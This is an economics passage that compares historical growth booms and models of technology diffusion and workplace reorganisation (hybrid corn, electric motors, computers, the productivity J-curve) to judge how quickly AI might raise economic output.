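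Economists offer three main explanations for West Germany's post-war boom. The first is that the country was rebuilding. The second is catch-up growth. West Germany had less capital per worker and more small farms than Britain, so it could gain by investing and by moving people from farms into industry. Mancur Olson suggested the third, that dictatorship, defeat and occupation had broken up the cartels and lobbies that normally hold an economy back.

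*Understanding West German Economic Growth in the 1950s* (Eichengreen and Ritschl, 2008) compares these explanations with the figures. The capital stock grew by 6% a year, more slowly than output. Because capital accounts for only about a third of output, this explains about 2 of the 8 percentage points of annual output growth. If investment alone had been closing the gap, capital per worker would have had to grow about three times as fast as output per worker.

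The movement of workers out of farming explains even less of the growth. The share of workers outside farming rose from 78% in 1950 to 87% in 1960. Even on the most favourable assumption, that the people who left had been producing nothing on their farms, the shift would have added only about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth.

From mid-1944 Allied bombers concentrated on power stations, fuel plants and railways, and output in the future West Germany fell by about two-thirds within a year. Most factories survived, but they could not run without coal. Industrial capacity in 1948 was 13% higher than in 1936, while coal production in 1947 had been barely half its 1938 level. Eichengreen and Ritschl estimate that total factor productivity fell by almost 40% a year from 1944 to 1946, then grew by 15 to 20% a year until 1950. In 1950 it was still 30 to 40% below its 1941 level, which left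 room for another decade of fast growth.

Their TFP figures do not separate technology (A) from utilisation (u). A coal shortage can stop a steelworks even though its engineers know as much as before, so changes in utilisation probably explain much of the collapse and the rebound. If so, West Germany's recovery was more like the American recovery of the 1930s than the word "miracle" suggests.

The historian Tamás Vonyó reaches a similar view. West Germany "did not restart from scratch", he told Bocconi University, and millions of refugees from the east had enlarged its workforce. A column on the economics site VoxEU, which draws on his research, describes obstacles to the recovery. Bombing had destroyed so much city housing that workers were stuck in the countryside, far from the factories that needed them, and the division of Germany had cut western firms off from eastern suppliers. Clearing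 these obstacles took until the end of the 1950s.

Eichengreen and Ritschl find little support for Olson's argument. Unions and employers' associations soon returned in much the same form, and the big banks that the Americans had split up merged again after 1955. A law against cartels did not pass until 1957, and it exempted many of the industries that the Nazi government had regulated in the 1930s. Even after 1948, the government held down rents and the prices of coal, electricity and rail transport.

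This is evidence against the idea of a clean slate, but the currency reform could still have mattered. In VoxEU's account, continued recovery depended on the return of free prices and on American aid to pay for imports. On that reading, the reform allowed factories to resume production, and the depth of the collapse determined how far output could rebound.

Researchers disagree about how long the rebound lasted. *West German Growth and Institutions, 1945-90* finds that investment, labour and catch-up cannot fully explain German growth in the 1950s but explain it well from 1960 to 1973, which is consistent with reconstruction having ended by 1960. Vonyó (2008), in *Post-war reconstruction and the Golden Age of economic growth*, attributes most growth in the leading western economies to reconstruction in the 1960s as well as the 1950s. The answer depends on where output would have been without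 the wars. Eichengreen and Ritschl estimate this by extending Germany's growth rate from 1900 to 1913 over the next half-century, and a slightly different rate would move the end of the recovery by years.

### Japan from the 1950s to 1973

Japan also lost much of its output in 1945, but its boom lasted too long to be explained by recovery alone. Output per person passed its pre-war peak in the mid-1950s, and growth then sped up. From about 1955 to 1973 the economy grew 9 to 10% a year on average, with a peak of about 13%.

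Catch-up explains more of Japan's growth. Japanese firms could license methods that others had already proved. In the early 1950s, for example, the American firm Western Electric licensed the company that became Sony to make transistors. Households saved heavily, and companies invested the money in new factories and equipment. The share of workers in farming, forestry and fishing fell from about 40% in 1955 to under 15% by 1973. By the same generous calculation as for West Germany, that shift added about 1.4 percentage points to annual growth, twice the German figure.

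Occupation reforms, such as the break-up of large estates, may have helped, and so may the government's efforts to steer credit and imports towards chosen industries. It is hard to tell how much they helped, because other countries with quite different institutions also grew fast in these years. The oil shock of 1973 ended the boom abruptly, but by then Japan was already using the best available methods in many industries and had fewer left to borrow.

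### South Korea and China

South Korea's economy grew by 8 or 9% a year from the early 1960s to the mid-1990s, and China's by close to 10% a year from 1978 to 2010, although many economists think the official Chinese figures are somewhat too high. Both economies grew by about 15% in some individual years. At 8% a year, output grows tenfold in thirty years.

In the South Korean and Chinese booms, capital, hours of work and total factor productivity (TFP) all grew. Neither boom relied on reopening idle factories, as the American recovery of the 1930s had. If capital grows by 12% a year, hours by 3% and TFP by 3%, and capital's share of income is one third, output grows by 9% a year (4 + 2 + 3). Capital can grow that fast only if a country invests a very large part of its income, and South Korea and China both invested a third or more of theirs during much of their booms. Millions of people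 also left farms where they had produced little.

TFP could grow quickly because the technology already existed elsewhere. Japanese companies supplied much of the equipment and expertise for South Korea's first large integrated steelworks, which opened in 1973. China learned from foreign firms that built factories there, and it sold much of what those factories made to richer countries, where people already bought goods such as televisions.

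These are the most useful precedents for a lasting rise in output, because neither country fell back to its old path when growth slowed. But even with proven technology, willing foreign customers and a large reserve of rural labour, the fastest sustained growth was about a third of the 30% a year that counts as explosive.

### Guyana's oil boom

Guyana, a South American country of about 800,000 people, has exceeded that rate. It began producing offshore oil at the end of 2019, and its GDP grew by more than 40% in 2020 and more than 60% in 2022.

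At $70 a barrel, a single production vessel pumping 220,000 barrels a day produces oil worth $5.6 billion a year, slightly more than Guyana's entire output in 2019. ExxonMobil and its partners supplied the money, engineers and equipment, and the rest of the world bought the oil. Guyana's non-oil economy has also grown fast, at around 10% a year, as the government spends its oil revenue, but far more slowly than total GDP.

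The whole world could not grow like this, because it has no larger economy to supply its rigs and buy its exports. A small country that hosted many AI data centres might record similar growth while world output hardly changed, so very fast growth in one place would be poor evidence that AI had caused a general jump in output.

### The cases compared

| Episode | Main cause | Peak annual growth | Duration | Output afterwards |
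|---|---|---|---|---|
| US recovery, 1933–37 | Revived spending, which put idle workers and machines back to work | 12.9% (1936) | 4 years | Still below its earlier trend |
| US war production, 1941–44 | New workers, longer hours, state-financed plant | 18.9% (1942) | 4 years | Fell in 1945–47, then stayed close to its long-run trend |
| West Germany, 1948–60 | Repair of supply links, then investment and catch-up | Nearly 8% on average in the 1950s, faster before 1950 | About 12 years | Returned to its pre-1914 trend |
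| Japan, 1955–73 | Foreign methods, investment, workers leaving farms | About 13% | 18 years | Well above its pre-war trend |
| South Korea, 1960s–1990s | Foreign methods, investment, workers leaving farms | About 15% | Over 30 years | Far above its earlier trend |
| China, 1978–2010 | Foreign methods, investment, workers leaving farms | About 15% | Over 30 years | Far above its earlier trend |
| Guyana, since 2020 | Oil, with foreign capital and buyers | Over 60% (2022) | Continuing | Far above its earlier trend, but dependent on oil |

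In the large economies, the fastest rises in output were also the shortest, and they left output near its earlier growth path or below it. Where output moved to a new growth path, growth was slower but lasted for decades.

### Whether AI could take the place of foreign technology

Each of these booms drew on idle capacity, methods already known elsewhere, or capital and customers from a larger economy. A rich country near full employment has little idle capacity, and the world as a whole has no larger economy to draw on. To produce a similar boom, AI would have to provide new labour or new methods.

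In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate, Clancy and Besiroglu disagree about whether past booms make it more likely that AI could cause a jump in output. Besiroglu cites East Asia's double-digit growth as evidence that very fast growth is possible. Clancy accepts this as some evidence, but points out that none of these booms came from a sudden influx of intelligence.

Besiroglu answers that AI could change the supply of labour. Human populations can grow by only a few per cent a year, while companies can add computing power as fast as they can pay for it and build it. If AI could do everything that workers do, each new batch of chips would act like an inflow of trained staff. A rich country might then expand its workforce by building data centres, much as South Korea's industries expanded theirs for thirty years by drawing workers from farms.

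If AI systems added the equivalent of the entire human workforce over five years and nothing else changed, the growth formula implies that output would rise by 59% (a factor of 2 to the power of two-thirds), or nearly 10% a year on top of normal growth. That would be an economic jump by any reasonable definition, though well short of 30% a year. The addition to labour would be larger than the United States managed during the war, and the calculation assumes that AI could replace people in every kind of work, including manual work.

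The comparison between AI and borrowed know-how is weaker. South Korean managers could visit a working Japanese steelworks before they built their own. An economy that already uses the world's best methods has no such example to copy, so AI would have to help discover better methods, and people would have to test them. Discovery may become much faster, but we can't infer how much faster from East Asia's experience.

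Rich countries also have some catching up to do, because many of their firms are far less productive than the leaders in the same industry. An AI system that could do the work of a good production engineer for a small manufacturer might close part of that gap without any new invention. Wartime aircraft plants made similar gains when their managers adopted methods that other industries had already worked out. The gains from such a system would end once the weaker firms had caught up, so they would raise the level of output but not its long-run growth rate.

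## How technologies spread and how long it takes

A new technology raises an economy's output only as firms adopt it, so its effect on growth in any year depends on how many firms adopt it that year. Since the 1950s, economists have tracked the adoption of technologies ranging from seed corn to mobile phones. The share of people or firms that use a new technology usually follows an S-curve. It grows slowly at first, fastest at about the halfway point, and slowly again as it nears its ceiling.

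### The logistic formula

Most researchers describe the S-curve with the logistic function:

share of adopters in year t = K ÷ (1 + e^(−b × (t − m)))

K is the ceiling, the share that eventually adopts. The midpoint m is the year in which adoption reaches half of K, the slope b sets the speed, and e is a constant, about 2.718. Adoption takes 4.4 ÷ b years to go from 10% to 90% of K, and half that time to go from 25% to 75%.

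Iowa farmers planted hybrid corn on 0.7% of their corn land in 1933 and on 99.5% in 1943, according to figures quoted in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests* (Sutch 2008). If the ceiling was 100%, a logistic curve through these two points has a slope of about 1 and a midpoint of about 1938, and hybrids went from 10% to 90% of the land in a little over four years. Electric motors spread far more slowly through American factories. *Innovation and Diffusion* (Hall 2004) puts their share of factory horsepower at about 4% in 1898, and it leveled off at around 90% in about 1940.

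The formula describes a completed adoption better than it forecasts a new one, because the ceiling hardly affects the curve while few people have adopted the technology. A technology that will stop at 30% can look the same for years as one that will reach everyone.

### Why hybrid corn spread faster in Iowa than in Alabama

Hybrid corn comes from crossing inbred lines, and it yields more than ordinary wind-pollinated corn. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted a separate logistic curve to each of 31 states and the 132 farming districts within them, and asked why the curves differed. Stokey (2020), in *Technology Diffusion*, notes that every curve fitted the data closely.

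Some areas adopted hybrid corn later than others partly because suitable seed became available there later. Breeders had to develop a hybrid for each area's climate, and seed companies went first to the places where they could sell the most. Parts of Iowa had hybrids on 10% of their corn land in 1936, but parts of Alabama did not reach that level until after 1948.

Once hybrid seed was on sale, farmers adopted it faster where they stood to gain more. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, reports that hybrids raised yields by about 15 to 20% almost everywhere. A 20% gain adds 10 bushels an acre on land that yields 50, but only 4 on land that yields 20. Farmers switched fastest in the Corn Belt, where yields were high, and differences in yields and in corn acreage per farm explained much of the variation in speed.

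Profit also affected how much of the corn crop eventually became hybrid. By 1959 nearly all the corn in the Corn Belt was hybrid. In the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, the share had settled at 30 to 60%, because yields there were low and unreliable and many farmers risked losing money on the seed.

A large gain gives people more reason to switch and is easier to notice. Almost no farmer planted all of his corn land with hybrids the first time, and each trial took a growing season. Firms can test software much faster. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a 2026 paper about AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks), suggests that cheap experiments may let new ways of working spread faster than they did under electrification.

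Edwin Mansfield found a similar pattern in heavier industry in a 1961 study of twelve innovations in coal, steel, brewing and railways. Nearly all of them required expensive new equipment. According to Stokey, an innovation took 7.8 years on average to reach half of the large firms in an industry, with a range from under a year to 15 years. Firms adopted an innovation sooner when it was more profitable, and later when it cost a lot relative to their assets.

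Sutch disputes Griliches's assumption that hybrid corn was clearly superior from the beginning. Griliches's evidence on yields dated from 1940 or later. Sutch examined field trials in Iowa from 1926 to 1940 and found that hybrids nearly always yielded more, but a higher yield did not guarantee a higher profit because farmers had to buy hybrid seed every year instead of saving their own. Sutch attributes the early switch to a publicity campaign by the US Department of Agriculture, whose head, Henry Wallace, had founded the leading hybrid seed company. Severe droughts in 1934 and 1936 then showed farmers that one experimental hybrid could survive with little rain.

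This is a good objection to the claim that profit set off adoption in Iowa. It is weaker against the regional comparison, because most of the land outside Iowa switched to hybrids after 1936, when farmers had seen them survive a drought and breeders were improving them every year.

That steady improvement is a problem for the formula, in which adoption depends only on time. Griliches later admitted he was "not entirely happy" with it, and had tried an alternative in which adoption depended directly on profitability.

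### Learning from others, or waiting until it pays

Economists have two main explanations for the S-curve. One is that people learn about a technology from those who already use it. If s is the share of adopters and everyone will adopt in the end, the rate of adoption is

change in s per year = b × s × (1 − s)

Adoption is slow at first because there are few users to learn from, and it slows again later because few people are left to persuade. With a slope of 1, as in Iowa, adoption rises by 9 percentage points a year when s is 10%, by 25 points when it is 50%, and by 9 points again when it is 90%. The logistic function solves this equation exactly.

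The rival explanation is that adopters differ in how much they gain. Suppose every firm already knows all about a new machine, and a few would gain a great deal from it, most a moderate amount, and a few very little. If the price falls steadily, only the firms with the most to gain buy at first. Sales peak when the price reaches what the typical firm is willing to pay, then tail off. The share of firms using the machine again follows an S-curve, even though no firm has learned about it from another.

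Both processes can operate at once, and a rough S-shape is not enough to tell which matters more. *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations* (Young, 2009) compares three ways earlier adopters can influence later ones. In contagion, people adopt after contact with a user. In social influence, they adopt once enough others have. In social learning, they wait for evidence that the technology works. The exact shape of the curve differs among the three, so detailed data can help tell them apart.

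The history of the tractor supports the view that people adopt a technology at different times because they gain different amounts from it. Tractors went on sale in the United States around 1910, but farmers took until about 1960 to finish replacing their horses. Stokey describes work by Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri, who traced the delay to the cost of labour. The quality-adjusted price of a tractor fell most sharply before 1920, but few farmers bought one then. Farm wages stayed roughly flat until the mid-1930s and then rose steeply, which made labour-saving machines much more attractive to farmers who had already known about tractors for decades.

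How fast a technology spreads also depends on what people already have. Radios and automatic washing machines both reached American homes in the early 1920s, and radio spread much faster. Hall suggests that this was partly because people could already buy hand-operated washing machines, while nothing else did the job of a radio. Old technologies can also improve in response to new ones, as sailing ships did when they had to compete with steam.

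These explanations imply different remedies for slow adoption. If firms are waiting to learn from others, published results and experienced consultants would speed adoption. If they are waiting until the technology is profitable to use, only a better or cheaper product would. Most firms have heard of AI, but they may still not know what it would do for their own business.

### Adoption lags in 166 countries

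Showing how long adoption typically takes requires data on many technologies. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated the time between invention and first use in a given country for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. This adoption lag averaged 45 years and was shorter for newer technologies.

Records of first use are patchy, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the dates from later statistics, such as the tonnage of a country's steamships or the number of its cars. In their model, a technology is a growing family of production methods. The second method doubles the range available, while the hundredth adds only 1%, so use grows steeply at first and then levels off towards a steady trend. After allowing for the size and income of the economy, the relationship is roughly

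log of use = height + trend × t + c × ln(t − T)

T is the year of adoption, and c is a constant for each technology. The last term adds c ÷ (t − T) to annual growth, which is c ÷ 5 five years after adoption and c ÷ 50 fifty years after. So a country where growth in use is slowing sharply probably adopted the technology recently, while a country on a nearly straight path adopted it long ago. The height of the curve does not affect the estimate of T, so low use alone does not make a country count as a late adopter.

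Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft estimates that merchant steamships and motor ships were adopted in 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. Counted from the first American steamboat patent in 1788, the lags range from 25 to 171 years.

In nearly a third of the 1,278 cases with enough data, the method dated adoption to more than ten years before the technology was invented, and the researchers discarded those results. Some of the data were too noisy, and some began long after adoption, when the curve was already almost straight. The formula also fits badly when something interrupts the trend, as when Japan lost most of its merchant fleet in the Second World War. The average is a reasonable guide to the broad pattern, but any single date could be wrong by years.

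*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) updated the estimates for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. It covered 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. Some of its results are below.

| Technology | Year of invention used | Average adoption lag |
|---|---|---|
| Spindles for spinning cotton | 1779 | 117 years |
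| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Electric vehicles | 1973 | 37 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

Adoption lags have clearly fallen, though solar power and electric vehicles are exceptions. The choice of invention date also exaggerates some of the contrasts. The lag for solar power is measured from a silicon cell made in a laboratory, decades before panels were cheap enough for most uses. The lag for 4G is measured from its commercial launch in Norway, when engineers had finished the development work and phone companies already had masts and customers.

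### Arrival and intensity of use

A technology can reach a country long before it makes much difference there. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) separates when a technology arrives from how much a country uses it, by comparing curves of use over time. If a country's telephone curve has the same shape as the American one but lies further to the right, telephones arrived later there. If it lies lower, the country uses fewer telephones for an economy of its size.

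Across 25 technologies and 139 countries, Comin and Mestieri found that poor countries have been adopting new technologies sooner after rich countries do, but falling further behind in how much they use them. On average, countries outside the West used a technology about half as intensively as Western ones. In a growth model, these two trends accounted for about three-quarters of the widening in the income gap between Western and non-Western countries from 1820 to 2000. Late adoption mattered most in the nineteenth century, and low intensity of use in the twentieth.

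The WIPO estimates suggest that developing countries use technologies 53% as intensively as rich countries, with signs of convergence for mobile networks. For 4G, the estimate for developing countries is 35% higher than for rich ones. But the mobile data count everyone who lives within reach of a signal, whether or not they use it, so the data are weak evidence that use has converged.

Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006), in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that technologies do not follow a logistic S-curve when the data include how much each adopter uses them. The share of firms with a computer can level off while the number of computers per worker keeps rising. A chatbot can reach a country on the day of its release, which makes the adoption lag almost zero, but its effect on output depends on how much work people do with it.

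### Why 45 years is a poor forecast for a leading economy

The average lag of 45 years covers 166 countries, most of them far from the technological frontier, so adding it to the date of AI's invention would not reliably predict when AI will affect the economy. The United States and Britain adopted technologies much sooner than the rest of the world. The American lag for steamships and motor ships was 25 years, while half of all countries took about a century or more.

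The result also depends heavily on the starting date. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) dates AI's breakthrough to 2012 (the image-recognition system AlexNet), its first usable product to 2019 (the language model GPT-2) and its mass standard to 2022 (ChatGPT). Adding 45 years gives 2057, 2064 or 2067. Counting from 1956, when researchers adopted the name "artificial intelligence", gives 2001. Comparisons between technologies need equivalent starting points. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, for example, counts from each technology's first mass-market product and finds that generative AI has spread through American workplaces faster than the personal computer did.

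We also can't simply extend the trend towards shorter lags. In Comin and Hobijn's draft, technologies invented ten years later had average lags 4.3 years shorter. Extending that trend from the 14-year lag for personal computers gives a lag of zero for technologies invented around 2006 and negative lags for later ones.

The average adoption lag could also understate how long technologies take to spread, because a lag ends when a country begins to use a technology, before its use becomes widespread. American factories were already using electric motors in 1898, but the switch took another four decades. For a leading economy, the time from early to widespread use is the more useful measure.

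### How the size of a gain and its speed combine

Suppose that a technology will eventually raise output by a fraction G, and that the logarithm of output rises in step with a logistic adoption share:

log of output = normal trend + ln(1 + G) × share of adopters

Let D be the number of years that adoption takes to go from 10% to 90%. At the midpoint, the share of adopters grows by b ÷ 4 a year, and b equals 4.4 ÷ D, so

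peak extra growth = ln(1 + G) × 1.1 ÷ D

If the gain G is 19%, a figure from an economic model of automation, then ln(1 + G) is 0.174. With a D of 30 years, roughly the time electric motors took to spread through American factories, the technology adds about 0.6 percentage points to growth at its peak. It adds 1.3 points if D is 14.6 years and 4.3 points if D is 4.4 years. These two shorter times come from research on how firms adapt to new technology. All three paths end in the same 19% level gain, like the one Baily and colleagues describe for the light bulb.

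| Years from 10% to 90% adoption | Extra growth at the peak from a 19% gain | Peak annual growth if output eventually doubles | Total gain needed for growth to peak at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 points | 4.6% | Output × 750 |
| 14.6 | 1.3 points | 7.5% | Output × 25 |
| 4.4 | 4.3 points | 21% | Output × 2.6 |

The last two columns assume normal growth of 2% a year. On the fastest path, the 19% gain would lift growth to about 6.5%. That would count as an economic jump, but growth would stay above 5% for only about three years. Explosive growth of 30% a year would require a technology that multiplied output by 2.6 on the fastest path and by 25 on the 14.6-year path. If the technology spread at the pace of the electric motor, it would have to make the economy 750 times as productive, which no plausible technology would do.

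A jump therefore requires both a large gain and fast diffusion. Faster diffusion matters more when the target is higher, because halving the diffusion time reduces the required multiple to its square root, for example from 25 to 5.

The calculation assumes that each firm gets the full benefit as soon as it adopts. If firms need years to learn how to use the technology, the same gain arrives over a longer period and the peak is lower. But if the firms with the most to gain adopt first, more of the benefit arrives early.

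A general-purpose technology also keeps improving, so several S-curves can overlap. If a new 19% gain began to spread every four years, growth would eventually settle about 4.3 percentage points higher, however slowly each gain spread. But growth would take roughly as long to reach that rate as a single gain takes to spread. If each gain took 30 years to spread, growth would pick up gradually over that period.

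## Reorganising work and learning new skills

A firm seldom gets the full benefit of a new technology immediately, because it usually has to reorganise its work first and its staff need time to learn. American factories began using electric motors in about 1883, but their productivity did not surge until the 1920s. Computers also took decades to raise measured productivity.

### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

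In a typical nineteenth-century factory, one steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines. It turned a line shaft, a metal rod that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor. Belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and then down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the line shaft. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the drawbacks. The whole system turned from morning to night even if only a few machines were in use, and the shafting alone took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. If the engine broke down, the factory could stop.

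The first factories to buy large electric motors put them where the steam engine had been. In 1895, at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts. The motor let the mill use power from a dam upriver, but nothing changed on the factory floor.

During the 1890s some manufacturers divided their machines into groups and gave each group its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors this way. With this "group drive", managers could shut down idle departments and put machines for related jobs in the same room. Coal use typically fell by 20 to 25%. But fuel was only 0.5 to 3% of the cost of production, so the saving lowered total costs by less than 1%.

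"Unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor, brought much larger gains. Managers could now place machines in the order the work passed through them. With no shafts overhead, cranes could carry heavy parts anywhere in the building, and the light was better. David and Wright (1999) explain in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that roofs and walls no longer had to support the shafting, so firms could put up lighter, single-storey plants. In 1901 an engineering professor summarised manufacturers' reports that output had risen by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machines and workers. Those reports came from enthusiasts, so the typical gain was probably smaller, but it must still have been far larger than the saving on coal.

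The figures below come from Devine, in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*.

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power | Output per hour (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | Under 1% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

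Between 1919 and 1929, factory output rose by 64%, although hours worked fell by 5% and capital grew by only 8%. David and Wright estimate that total factor productivity (TFP) in manufacturing grew by more than 5% a year in that decade, after growing by less than 1% a year for some thirty years. TFP growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, so the cause was probably something that affected nearly all factories. Output per unit of capital rose most in the industries that electrified fastest.

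Electric motors were one of several causes. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had more reason to save labour. Henry Ford's assembly-line methods were spreading at the same time, and they worked best in plants with flexible electric power. Nobody has cleanly separated the effects of these changes.

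The surge was also much weaker outside manufacturing, so the benefits of factory electrification did not make the whole economy jump when they finally arrived. Over the decade, TFP rose by 76% in factories but by only 22% in the private economy as a whole, or about 2% a year.

### Why the change took so long

David and Wright attribute most of the delay in adopting individual electric motors to old factories that still worked. A few manufacturers were running each machine on its own motor before 1900, so the delay had little to do with invention. The full gain required a new factory layout, and few owners would scrap a usable building and its drive shafts. Many firms switched only when they built new plants during the investment boom of the 1920s.

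Unit drive also cost more to install. Machines that shared a motor rarely all worked hard at once, so the motor had to meet only their average load. An individual motor had to meet its own machine's maximum load, so unit drive often required five to seven times as much total motor capacity. Toolmakers also had to redesign their products. By 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted 30% of their range for individual motors, and a 1928 textbook still described built-in motors as a trend. Cheap power from electric utilities became widely available only in the 1910s.

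Expertise was scarce as well. Engineers argued for a quarter of a century over whether to use group or unit drive, and in 1926 a General Electric specialist was still recommending group drive for many uses. The Detroit Edison Company began lending motors to manufacturers in 1905 and did the engineering work for free, because a factory that installed motors badly might gain very little from them.

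### Computers and the Solow paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review*: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The remark became known as the Solow paradox. According to official figures available a decade later, TFP growth in American business averaged 0.11% a year from 1988 to 1996, nearly 2 percentage points below its pace from 1950 to 1972.

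The economic historian Paul David answered Solow in 1990 with the history of the electric motor. He restated the argument in *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000), estimating that computers had spread about as far through American business by the late 1980s as electrification had through factories by the start of the twentieth century. Computers supplied 0.56% of the services that firms got from their equipment in 1979 and 13.8% in 1990. If computers followed the same path as electrification, the large productivity gains were still to come.

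Others thought businesses owned too few computers to raise growth much. Daniel Sichel calculated that hardware and software added about 0.26 percentage points a year to output growth from 1987 to 1993. This small contribution explains why computers had not produced a boom, but as David pointed out, it does not explain why TFP growth had nearly stopped.

David also blamed the way firms used personal computers. In the 1970s, offices bought dedicated word processors to produce contracts and insurance forms. In the 1980s they replaced these with personal computers, which could do many other things, but staff then spent time on formatting, upgrades and repairs. Many firms used personal computers mainly as terminals for an old central computer, much as early electric factories used motors to turn old shafts.

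Growth in output per hour nearly doubled in the late 1990s, and the Cato Institute dates the end of this faster growth to the mid-2000s. Part of the gain came from the computer industry, which was making much better machines each year, and part came from other firms that bought them. Total factor productivity (TFP) kept growing quickly after the technology investment boom ended in 2000. This is consistent with firms still learning to use what they had bought, though other business improvements may have contributed.

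David had thought this acceleration possible, but it does not prove the analogy right. He warned against using the electric motor to predict the path of the computer, because a similar pace in two cases can be a coincidence.

Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt tested this more directly, using data on 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. When they compared changes over a single year, computers added about as much to output as their cost would suggest. Over periods of five to seven years, the contribution was up to five times as large. They attributed the difference to slow changes in organisation, such as giving front-line staff more authority. Firms that combined heavy computer spending with decentralised work were about 5% more productive than firms that did neither, while firms that bought computers without reorganising work could end up worse off.

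Their case of a medical products manufacturer shows how hard the change could be. The company installed flexible, computer-controlled machinery, but its workers kept using methods that had suited the old equipment, and the gains did not appear. Managers eventually moved the machines to a new site with hand-picked younger staff. The new plant did so well that they had its windows painted black to keep competitors from looking in. A competitor that bought the same machines would not have known how to organise the work around them.

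A weakness of the statistical evidence is that well-managed firms may be quicker both to buy computers and to decentralise, so good management may explain some of the gain.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising a firm is a form of investment, because it takes working time now and brings benefits later. The new procedures, training and know-how are intangible capital, which the national accounts mostly do not count as output. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, show that official statistics therefore understate productivity growth early in a technology's life and overstate it later. On a chart, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly like the letter J.

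Let Y be measured output, N the value of the intangible assets that firms build in a year, and S the stock they have already built. True output is Y + N. Suppose that the amounts of labour and ordinary capital stay constant. True output can then grow only through better methods or more intangible capital:

growth of true output = true TFP growth + β × growth of S

Here β is the share of income that intangible capital earns, which is small at first. If n is the share of N in true output, the growth of true output is also the weighted average (1 − n) × growth of Y + n × growth of N. Statisticians see only Y, and with the other inputs constant they record its growth as TFP growth. Putting the two expressions together gives

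measured TFP growth = true TFP growth + β × growth of S − n × (growth of N − growth of Y)

When firms begin to reorganise, N grows much faster than Y, and the last term pulls measured growth below true growth. Later N levels off while S is still growing, so measured growth is too high. The error disappears once S grows no faster than the other inputs.

In a made-up example, a firm has 100 workers, who each produce one unit a year. For three years, ten of them stop producing and instead write procedures, organise data and train colleagues for a new AI system. When the system is ready, they go back to production, and the firm makes 112 units a year. The project took 30 worker-years, or 30 units of lost output. If an ordinary investment of that size earns 10% a year, 3 of the 12 extra units are a normal return on the project and the other 9 come from a real improvement in methods.

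| Year | Workers producing goods | Measured output | Output including intangibles | Official TFP change | True TFP change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | – | – |
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 100 | −10% | 0% |
| 2 | 90 | 90 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 90 | 90 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100 | 112 | 112 | +24% | +9% |
| 5 | 100 | 112 | 112 | 0% | 0% |

In year 1 the firm seems to have become 10% less productive, although its staff work just as well as before. In year 4 the official gain is nearly three times the true one. Over the whole period the official figures show a rise of 12%, more than the true 9%, because they leave out the intangible capital the firm now uses.

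The dip in national output depends on how many firms reorganise at once. If firms spread their three-year projects evenly over thirty years, about a tenth of them would be reorganising at any time, and measured output would be 1% lower than otherwise, which few people would notice. If all firms reorganised in the same three years, measured output would fall by 10%, as in a severe recession, and then rise sharply. So if AI spread very quickly, output might fall before it jumped.

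Brynjolfsson and colleagues found large effects of this kind for software and smaller ones for computer hardware. When they counted the related intangible capital, American TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level. In an earlier version, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) put the gap at 11.3% at the end of 2004. The gap widened by about 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates. Productivity growth fell by much more than that after the mid-2000s, so uncounted intangibles can explain only a small part of the slowdown.

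These estimates rely on share prices. If investors value a firm at much more than its buildings and equipment, the method treats some of the difference as intangible capital. But investors may also be paying for market power, or they may be too optimistic. The 2018 version, which predates the generative AI boom, found that AI's effect on measured productivity was small but growing.

### Firms that have adopted AI

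Kristina McElheran and co-authors tested the J-curve on American manufacturers, using Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021. Factories that adopted industrial AI became less productive and less profitable in the short run. They also held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and employed fewer people, as one would expect during a reorganisation. Among firms that survived, those that had adopted AI before 2017 grew faster later on, but this comparison leaves out firms that failed after a bad adoption.

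Older businesses lost the most. About a third of their loss came from abandoning established management practices, such as tracking production targets. This is good evidence that AI can disrupt a working organisation. But the study covers AI used in factory processes before ChatGPT existed. An office assistant that answers questions in plain language may cause less disruption.

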